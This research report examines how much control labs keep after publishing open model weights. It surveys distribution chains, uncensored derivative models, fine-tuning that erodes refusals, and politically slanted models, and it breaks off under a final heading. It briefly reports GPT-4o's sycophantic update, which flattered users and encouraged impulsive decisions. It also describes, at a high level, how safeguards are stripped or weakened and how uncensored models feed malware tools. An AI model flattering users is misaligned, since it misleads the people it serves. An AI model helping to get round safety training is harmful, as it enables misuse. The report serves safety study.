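# What AI labs can still influence after releasing open model weights

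## What does a lab give up, and what can it still decide, when it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, the French company Mistral and Chinese firms such as Z.AI have released such models. A hosted, closed-weight model stays on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests through a website or an API (a channel that lets one program call another). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of options between full closure and full openness. It also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", because most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private.

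Open-weight models are now close to the strongest closed ones on some tasks. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100 on software tasks that Amazon (2026) drew from its own business, compared with 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, and 85.3 for Anthropic's current Opus 5.5. The gap was wider on a public science test, where the best open-weight model in Amazon's comparison scored 35.7 and the best closed one 70.2.

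### Weights and training

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to compute its output from its input, through a very long series of arithmetic operations. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, describes them as the values a model has learned during training. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion parameters. Its 60.8-gibibyte file fits on an ordinary external drive, and the model runs without any connection to OpenAI.

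Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, and 2.1 million hours of processor time for the whole gpt-oss-120b training run. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers usually start by training the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and each update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

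This second phase includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard for developers to remove afterwards. A model that refuses a question may therefore still have the knowledge to answer it.

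Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and anyone with the weights can do it. NTIA points out that it takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. A university might use it to add a language that the original data had little of, and someone else might use much the same procedure to remove the model's refusals.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

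Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show what a lab gives up. On 24 April the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it served through ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the next two days. Late on 27 April they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's first message, to reduce the problem. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to get the fix.

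On 5 August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion. It warned in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI also says on a help page that it does not receive the data users send to copies they host themselves. Casper and colleagues compare the two cases and call the gpt-oss release "not reversible". They argue that OpenAI would have had no reliable way to recall gpt-oss, though they do not allege that it needed recalling.

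The GPT-4o episode also shows how much labs rely on watching a model in use. Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the problem became clear only after OpenAI released the model to the public. A lab that publishes weights can't repair the copies other people run, and it loses most of the information that would show those copies need repair.

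A lab keeps some influence over a model after publishing its weights. It can remove the files from a download site, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* counts as a way to slow the spread, and it can publish a safer version to make the old one obsolete. Neither step affects copies already in circulation, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that an update helps only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. Removal is even harder if the lab never relied on a central site, as when Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA notes that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal tools such as takedown requests more useful.

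A lab can also offer the same model both ways. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use Ergo through Amazon's Bedrock service or download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Amazon can change or withdraw the version it hosts on Bedrock, but not the copies customers have downloaded.

### The path from lab to application

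Most people who use an open-weight model never handle the files the lab uploaded. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four sites that offer the weights for download, seven companies that sell access to the model through their own services, and programs that can run it. Each of these intermediaries can pass on the lab's choices or change them.

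The lab first posts the model on a hosting site, where it decides almost everything, including which files to post, when, and under which licence. It can also ask people to accept conditions before downloading. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes Hugging Face as close to an "obligatory passage point", because it combines file storage and conversion with loading features built into the programs that run models.

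Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision, so that a large model fits on a smaller machine. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a file format for running models locally, and found usable files in 198 of them, from 61 publishers. The publisher of a compressed copy is usually a third party, which also packs in the chat template, the small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. None of the 198 repositories recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild the file and check it against the source. Such checks are still possible in principle. In a trial on four repositories, the researchers supplied two missing details and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on standard desktop-type processors.

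A lab's digital signature on its original weights does not verify the converted copy that a local user runs, and that copy keeps the lab's default settings only if the converter preserved them. Labs can rely less on converters by publishing a compressed version themselves. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, storing most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, which lets the larger model run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

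Serving software then loads the file and handles requests. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that serving settings affect a model's behaviour, and that different programs can produce different numerical results from identical weights. The lab can publish reference code and work with software projects before launch. OpenAI released an open-source implementation of the chat format gpt-oss uses, and Meta supplied code to speed up Muse Spark Open in a common serving program.

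Some users make derivative models by fine-tuning the weights or merging them with others. At this stage the lab relies on its licence terms and on whatever training survives the changes. The last stage is the application, where a developer writes a system prompt, connects tools and decides whether to filter inputs and outputs. In its model card, OpenAI tells developers that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. It also publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that developers can choose to install to classify content against a policy they write.

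### Four kinds of upstream measure

An upstream measure is a choice the lab makes before or at release that can affect copies it no longer controls. The UK AI Security Institute divides these measures into those built into the model, those placed around it and procedural ones, while Casper and colleagues arrange technical safeguards by stage of a model's life. The four groups below are based on where each measure sits, because that determines what a user must do to get around it. OpenAI used all four kinds with gpt-oss.

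| Where the measure sits | Examples | What it takes to escape it | In gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the weights | Data filtering, refusal training, tamper-resistant training | Altering the model, or getting round its training with clever prompts | A filter on hazardous biological and other material in pretraining; refusal training |
| In files shipped beside the weights | Chat template, default system prompt, guard models | Editing, replacing or leaving out a file | A custom chat format with reference code |
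| In legal terms | Licence, usage policy | Ignoring the terms and accepting any legal risk | Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy |
| In the timing of release | Testing before release, staged access | Waiting until the weights are public | Tests on deliberately altered versions before publication |

Some techniques, such as watermarking, fall under more than one heading. A watermark is a statistical signal in a model's output that can be used to identify it later. Some watermarks depend on the software that generates the text, so a user can switch them off. Developers can train others into the weights, which makes them harder to remove.

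Timing differs from the lab's other decisions because its direct effect ends on release day. The period before release is also the lab's last chance to change every copy at once. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral published the weights on 29 October 2026 after three weeks of extra training, which raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. A lab could use a similar period for safety training or outside tests.

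### How to judge a measure

Four quantities determine how much difference an upstream measure makes. The first is reach, the share of downstream use that the measure touches. A default in a chat template, for example, has no reach among people whose software supplies a different template. The second is retention, the share of the copies it touches in which people leave it in place. The third is the size of the effect where the measure stays, and the fourth is the difficulty of removal, meaning the skill, data, computing power and time required.

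An invented example shows how the first three combine. Suppose a lab ships a default setting that touches 80% of all use of its model. Downstream users keep the setting in 70% of those copies, and where they keep it, it cuts some harm by half. If the harm is spread evenly across all use, the overall reduction is

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.28, or 28%.

That answer depends heavily on the assumption that harm is spread evenly across use, so that 56% of it occurs in the 56% of use where the setting is in force (0.80 × 0.70). More generally, the reduction is the effect multiplied by the share of the harm that arises where the setting is in force. With the same setting and rate of adoption, the reduction would be 1% if nearly all the harm came from people who remove the setting and only 2% arose where it is in force. It would be 45% if the harm consisted mainly of accidents among people who never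 change a default and 90% arose where the setting is in force.

For this reason, determined misusers and ordinary developers need separate assessments. Tse and colleagues similarly separate misuse risks from accident risks. An ordinary developer wants a working product and has little reason to remove a safeguard that causes no trouble, so reach and retention matter most. The UK AI Security Institute considers add-on safeguards such as filters trivial to disable, but still useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers. Developers can also weaken a safeguard unintentionally, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

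We can infer very little about determined misusers from how many ordinary users keep a model's safeguards. For determined misusers, the main question is how hard the safeguards are to remove. Researchers have no common unit for this difficulty and variously measure it in training steps, tokens, computing power or effort. It also depends on who is removing the safeguards. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But one group can remove the safeguards and share the result, and everyone who downloads that version is spared the work of removing them.

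Any estimate of misuse also needs a baseline, which is what people can already do with other models and technologies. The risk that a release adds to this baseline is its marginal risk. OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning a version for harmful biological capability and comparing it with existing open models. On most of the evaluations, at least one existing model came close to the fine-tuned version without any such fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. The comparison assessed what a misuser could gain in August 2025 and did not measure how often an ordinary developer's product would go wrong.

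## What do people do with published weights?

Most evidence about the use of open-weight models comes from Hugging Face. Each public model's page there shows its download count and, if the uploader declares it, the model it derives from. The site grew from 2.43 million public models in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm. These include image generators, speech recognisers and classifiers as well as language models.

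### Models and downloads

Most of these models get few downloads. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of them have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads in more detail, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. To keep automated software from inflating the figures, they counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total. The 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week made up about 0.15% of the models on the site and accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

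Use in public applications is also concentrated in a small share of models. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) examined links between models and Spaces, the small applications that people host on Hugging Face. Only a small fraction of models had any links, and the most-linked tenth of those accounted for 79.8% of the total.

A few popular developers could therefore affect a large share of downloads with a single upstream measure, however many models exist. But download figures mostly reflect small models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and gpt-oss-120b is almost 300 times larger. Worries about dangerous capabilities centre on the largest models, which account for a small share of downloads.

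### Compressed copies and other derivatives

For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found that 750,495 had records that named a parent model. After cleaning the data, they sorted the derivatives by how people had made them.

| Kind of derivative | What its maker does | Number of models |
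|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuned model | Updates the original weights with new data | 243,502 |
| Quantized model | Stores the weights with less precision | 124,908 |
| Merged model | Combines the weights of several models | 14,455 |

Adapters and fine-tuned models, the two kinds that involve further training, make up nearly four fifths of these derivatives. The real numbers are higher, because many uploaders don't declare a parent. (Researchers have methods for tracing descent without a declaration, which a later section covers.)

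Many users download repackaged copies of a model, so they get the lab's defaults only if the repackager kept them. Among the most-downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues studied, quantized (compressed) models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three accounts that mainly repackage other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) supplied over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The official accounts of DeepSeek and Qwen, the Chinese developers behind many of that year's most popular models, together supplied about 14%.

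Unaltered use is the hardest kind to count because it produces no new model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists 68.3 million downloads of OpenAI's own copy of gpt-oss-20b and 37.8 million of its copy of gpt-oss-120b by 23 May 2026. Some people used the downloaded models unaltered and others fine-tuned them privately, but the figures can't be split between the two.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranges 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees. One tree starts with an IBM Granite language model that has 146 descendants. Eighteen derive directly from it, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, but the tree still runs to five generations.

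Laufer and colleagues also compared parent models with their fine-tuned children. The children tended to list fewer languages, with a strong drift towards English only. Their model cards, which describe a model and its risks, were about half as long as their parents' cards, and about 30% of derivative models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A warning in a lab's model card may therefore never reach people who use a derivative. Derivatives do inherit safeguards in the weights, though even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

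Many builders go back to the original model instead of extending someone else's derivative. Wei and colleagues measured this for 29,286 models that had both a parent and at least one descendant. For each one, they looked at the new models that appeared in the following 90 days and calculated

score = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z),

where X is the number of new models built on that model alone, Z the number built on its parent alone, and Y the number built on both. A score of 1 means that everyone moved to the newer model, and −1 means that everyone stayed with the parent. The average was −0.53. Part of this reflects the fame of the parents, since a popular original attracts many derivatives whatever its children are like. Even so, the pattern favours the releasing lab, because what it put into the original weights reaches many new derivatives directly, with no intermediate model in which someone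 could already have removed it.

### Labs whose models people build on

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models, leaving out compressed re-uploads and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

The accumulated total of derivatives is less lopsided. In a 2026 report that Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta's at roughly 58,000. Qwen gained between 180 and 210 derivative repositories a day over the first seven months of the year.

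A lab's influence over new derivatives can fade within two years, as Meta's did. In early 2026, Alibaba's training choices affected more new language-model derivatives than all other developers' choices combined. A safeguard that only American labs adopted would have missed most of those new derivatives.

### Copies altered to stop refusing

Some developers make derivatives specifically to remove refusals, and they usually call these models "uncensored". The largest recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, crawled the accounts of known producers, and had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 candidates. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, they found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models and 547 merges.

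These 12,182 repositories equal about 0.5% of the models Wei and colleagues counted in February 2026. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), looked only at language models and found 11,598 uncensored ones among more than 700,000, or no more than 1.7%. The two studies used different search methods, so the gap between their totals does not measure growth, but each found rapid growth in its own data. In the earlier study, new uploads rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs found that producers made about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once free software had automated the work.

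Producers tend to alter whichever models are already popular. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop or a home graphics card, make up 41% of the total.

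The small share of repositories is a poor measure of how many people use these models. The uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That total does not measure demand for harmful help either, since the tenth most downloaded model on the list, with 2.6 million downloads, was StarChat-β, a coding assistant. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads of modified models. Removing refusals did not make every model fully compliant. The models in that study complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to 10a Labs' summary.

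Usually one person alters a model and another repackages it. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, most of whom had published a single model. It also counted at least 1,011 redistributors, three of whom made 52% of the compressed copies. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually under other accounts, so taking down the original does little to reduce supply. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's classifications against human judgments and does not know their error rate.

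### Documented harm

The clearest evidence of harm concerns image models. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports the same finding, which does not include an estimate of how many people use image models this way. Because these offenders use modified models, an upstream safeguard that disappears when someone modifies the weights offers little protection against them.

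The evidence on language models is less direct. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored language model. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing software at 16% each. Nine projects were dedicated malware generators.

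A public code repository shows that somebody built a tool, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone used it to cause harm. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each on average (users star a project to bookmark it or show approval).

Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the jump in production of altered models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. One family of altered models that Ollama offers by default accounts for 30% of the applications. The developers seem to have used what was easiest to install. If so, the models that popular software offers by default could affect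 how much casual misuse occurs, even though a determined person can get the same weights elsewhere.

### Hosted and private use

Private machines send no usage records to anyone, so outsiders can only estimate the split between hosted and private use from partial evidence.

For hosted use, Lambert and Brand used data from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models and hosts. DeepSeek's models generated 31.1% of the text produced by open models there in January 2026. Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model, released a month earlier, already generated 27.2%, though its Hugging Face downloads had not risen comparably. A few very large models dominate this traffic. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter data because it covers a limited selection of users and models and favours models that lack an API elsewhere.

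About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Most uploaded models also have no ready-made hosted version. Laufer and colleagues found that people could call only 5.96% of them through Hugging Face without running the model themselves.

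Over 293 days of scanning, *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 machines in 130 countries that were running Ollama, a tool for self-hosting models, and were open to the public internet. A core of 23,000 machines produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the 175,000 could call outside tools, such as those for executing code, and most ran the same few models in identical formats. The count excludes machines behind firewalls, so the true number of Ollama installations is higher, perhaps far higher.

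Most use of the largest models probably runs through commercial hosts, while most use of models under 10 billion parameters probably runs on machines that users own or rent. The evidence is not enough to estimate the split for open models as a whole. Hosted use is easier for a lab to influence because the lab can negotiate safeguards with a few large hosts. However, some hosts want the safeguards removed. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it, and community accounts have since published 73 repackaged copies.

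### What download counts leave out

Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Automated software inflates them. For example, vLLM, a program for serving models, downloads an old 125-million-parameter Meta model whenever its developers run their tests, though hardly anyone uses that model. But a company can also download a model once and serve millions of requests from that copy. Downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, aren't counted.

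How downloads are counted can change which lab ranks higher. Lambert and Brand count every file request and put Qwen far ahead of DeepSeek. When Longpre and colleagues limited each user to one download a day and looked only at models less than a year old, DeepSeek's own account had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's had 4.6%. The two studies cover different periods and models, but repeated automated downloads of Qwen's many small models may also explain part of the difference between their results.

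Lambert and Brand argue that all the usage data they have correlates strongly with downloads. The correlation holds for the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but not for every lab. Meta was still second in total downloads in March 2026, although its models had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025.

Download counts don't record why people download a model. A safety researcher, a novelist and a fraudster who download the same uncensored model all add the same amount to its total. The counts also leave out private changes. If someone downloads a lab's original model, removes its refusals and never uploads the result, the data show only another download of the original.

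## How much of the lab's training survives ordinary fine-tuning?

Most developers fine-tune an open-weight model for purposes such as making it fluent in Japanese, better at maths or able to play a fictional character, rather than to remove its refusals. Their training can still weaken the lab's safeguards, because the same weights produce the model's refusals and the rest of its output.

### Refusals lost by accident

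Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two models with refusal training, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses, on average, than the originals. Lyu and colleagues later found a similar effect in a Llama 2 model trained on grade-school maths problems.

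In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues review those results and test how repeatable they are. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on Dolly and on an equally large sample of Alpaca, using versions of both datasets without any safety-related questions. They ran each of the four combinations of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data and gave every copy 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public safety test. Another model judged whether each reply gave substantial help.

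Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of unsafe requests fulfilled in all four combinations, but the size of the rise depended partly on chance. The gap between random seeds was widest when Llama was fine-tuned for four passes through Dolly: it fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. One fine-tuned model refused a request on one attempt and fulfilled it on the next. A developer who tests a single fine-tuned copy once can therefore get a misleading result, and so can a researcher who compares two protective methods with one run of each.

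The team also tested whether fine-tuning itself or the new material causes the damage. They kept the questions from both datasets, had Llama-3.2-1B write the answers, and trained the same model on what it had written. It fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than the copies trained on the datasets' original answers. With Dolly's questions, its safety improved after one pass, then ended slightly below where it had started. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from material that differs from what the model would have written itself.

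The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral published without that training. If the team used those versions, the models had few refusals to lose, and the rise may partly come from their learning to follow instructions of every kind. The finding about random seeds holds either way.

When the same team fine-tuned a closed model, GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's own service, the model instead scored as less harmful than before. Fraser and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service. Such safeguards would not protect published weights that people train elsewhere.

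Some harmless examples weaken safety training more than others. He et al. (2024) reported that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to weaken it most. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), they had searched ordinary data for examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal calculations. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) used a related kind of selection on models that take speech as input, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That figure is close to a worst case, since a developer with an ordinary dataset would not have picked the examples this way.

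### Role-play and reasoning

Companion apps and games often need a model that stays in character, and training a model to do this can weaken its refusals. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately for 95 characters. The average refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, with larger drops for more villainous characters.

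They then trained three models on ten of the characters and averaged refusal rates over three sets of harmful requests. The last column shows the result with SaRFT, a protective method the team developed.

| Model | Refusals before | After role-play tuning | After tuning with SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

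After fine-tuning on identical data, Llama lost 22 percentage points and Gemma lost 7, so the choice of starting model matters a good deal. On requests that used known tricks for getting round refusals, Llama's refusal rate fell from 78.8% to 46.1% after fine-tuning, while Qwen's and Gemma's, which were already below 50%, rose slightly.

SaRFT finds risky examples in the developer's data by comparing how likely the model is to write a given reply under two prompts, one that describes the character and one that adds unsafe instructions. If the second prompt makes the reply more likely, SaRFT treats the example as risky and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour on that example. The models' role-play scores were about the same with and without SaRFT.

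Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared VibeThinker-3B, a small model known for its maths, with the Qwen2.5-3B model it derives from. They sent each model 200 harmful requests, eight times each. A judge model found harmful help in 15.4% of VibeThinker's complete responses, including the visible reasoning, and in 10.5% of Qwen's.

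VibeThinker's makers changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison whether reasoning training caused the rise. Two other tests in the paper come closer to isolating its effect. The first used OLMo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes every stage of training. Starting from the same base model, the standard branch ended with 3.9% unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench and the reasoning branch with 7.6%, though the two branches also used different data. Refusal training had by then removed most of the unsafe answers, since the base model's rate was 39.0%.

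The second test involved no training. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns extended reasoning on or off, and the researchers compared both settings on identical weights.

| Qwen3 model size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the largest model was not statistically significant. Even so, some of the extra risk in a reasoning model may come from how people run it rather than from loss of the lab's training.

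Latif and colleagues also tried to repair VibeThinker. In each round they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored their replies, and moved the weights towards the copies that did better, while also pulling them back towards the starting weights. Using only 30 training prompts, they cut the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on a maths test fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. These results come from a single training run, and the same judge model guided the training and scored the result.

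All the open-weight text models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

The best-known explanation is that safety training is shallow, which Qi and colleagues set out in a 2025 paper. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

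P(reply) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

On one view, refusal training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in a reply. It makes a reply to a harmful request very likely to open with something like "I can't help with that", and the rest follows from the opening. The probabilities of later tokens stay closer to those of the pretrained model, which learned to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. Ordinary fine-tuning data consists almost entirely of replies that begin by answering the question, so training on it makes such openings more likely in general. A small shift in the first few tokens can then turn a refusal into an answer.

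*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations. One is that safety depends on a sparse set of parameters, which later training can easily disturb. Another, called elasticity, is that a model tends to return towards its pretrained state because pretraining used so much more data. A third is the fine-tuning data, particularly how similar the new examples are to those the lab used for safety training.

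These explanations can all be true at once, and the experiments above do not distinguish between them. Training a model on its own answers should change little about it, including the openings of its answers and its sensitive parameters, so Fraser and colleagues' result fits all of the explanations. The effect of villainous characters is more specific evidence that the content of the data matters.

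If the openings of replies are the weak point, a developer can protect them by penalising changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. *Shape it Up!* (2025) describes this earlier method and argues that it is too rigid, because a reply can begin with a refusal, turn harmful in the middle and end with another refusal. The paper's own method uses a guard model to score each training reply piece by piece. The model being fine-tuned learns normally from the pieces scored as safe and stays close to its original behaviour on the rest.

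SaRFT and both of these methods work during fine-tuning, so the downstream developer has to choose to use them. A lab could make that more likely by publishing fine-tuning code with one of them switched on. The effect of the prompt format used in fine-tuning is a separate problem, and so is training a model in advance to withstand deliberate tampering, which a later section covers.

### Political slant and avoided topics

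Chinese models are a useful test of whether trained behaviours other than refusals survive fine-tuning, because Chinese developers have legal reasons to train specific political behaviour into their models. A 2024 Chinese standard for public AI services requires a model to decline at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) looked for the stage of training where national bias appears. They compared seven base models, which have only had pretraining, with the chat models made from them. They gave each model short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, but the chat version scored +2.91 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's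 favour.

In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model toward its developer's home country or region. But only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and the other three Chinese chat models ended up near or below neutral. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have leanings that their forced-choice questions don't reveal.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports the same account of Qwen with a different method. The study trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless text. The two versions also matched on other subjects, but not on politically sensitive questions about China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such mismatch. A developer who builds on a lab's base model may therefore avoid much of this slant, but also starts without the lab's refusal training.

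The most direct evidence on derivatives comes from Japan, where six companies had released at least 19 models based on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) asked 25 models 300 questions in Chinese from a Chinese test set and counted replies containing stock phrases of refusal or reservation. On average, these phrases appeared in 40.7% of replies from 17 Chinese models, 11.7% from four Japanese derivatives of Qwen and 5.8% from four of Meta's Llama models.

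The derivatives' scores varied widely around their average. Two scored 0%, one 11% and one 35.7%. All four had been further pretrained on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why the results differed so much. They do not name the four models or compare each with its own parent, so the study can't show how much any one of them lost.

Counting refusal phrases is also a rough measure. Llama 2 13B scored 21.3%, probably because ordinary safety training led it to refuse some questions, which ask for help spreading false information. The count can also be too low. One Japanese derivative replied that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China", and the count misses such an answer unless it also contains one of the listed phrases.

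A slanted model often answers questions instead of refusing them. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 questions that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and three Western models did not flag as harmful. R1 refused to answer in 2.7% of cases. In the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard reply favourable to China. The behaviour was present in the weights DeepSeek released as well as in its online chatbot.

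The censorship also appears in smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, a process called distillation. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found far less censorship in DeepSeek itself than earlier work had found in the distilled models built on Qwen. But Qwen models avoid many of the same topics, so the distilled models' behaviour could have come from either Qwen or R1.

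How people run a model can also affect these results. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 China-related questions to several models and found that R1's answers differed from those of a group of mostly Western models. The copy of R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such difference. Anyone comparing a derivative with its parent therefore needs to run both the same way.

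### Attempts to retrain the slant away

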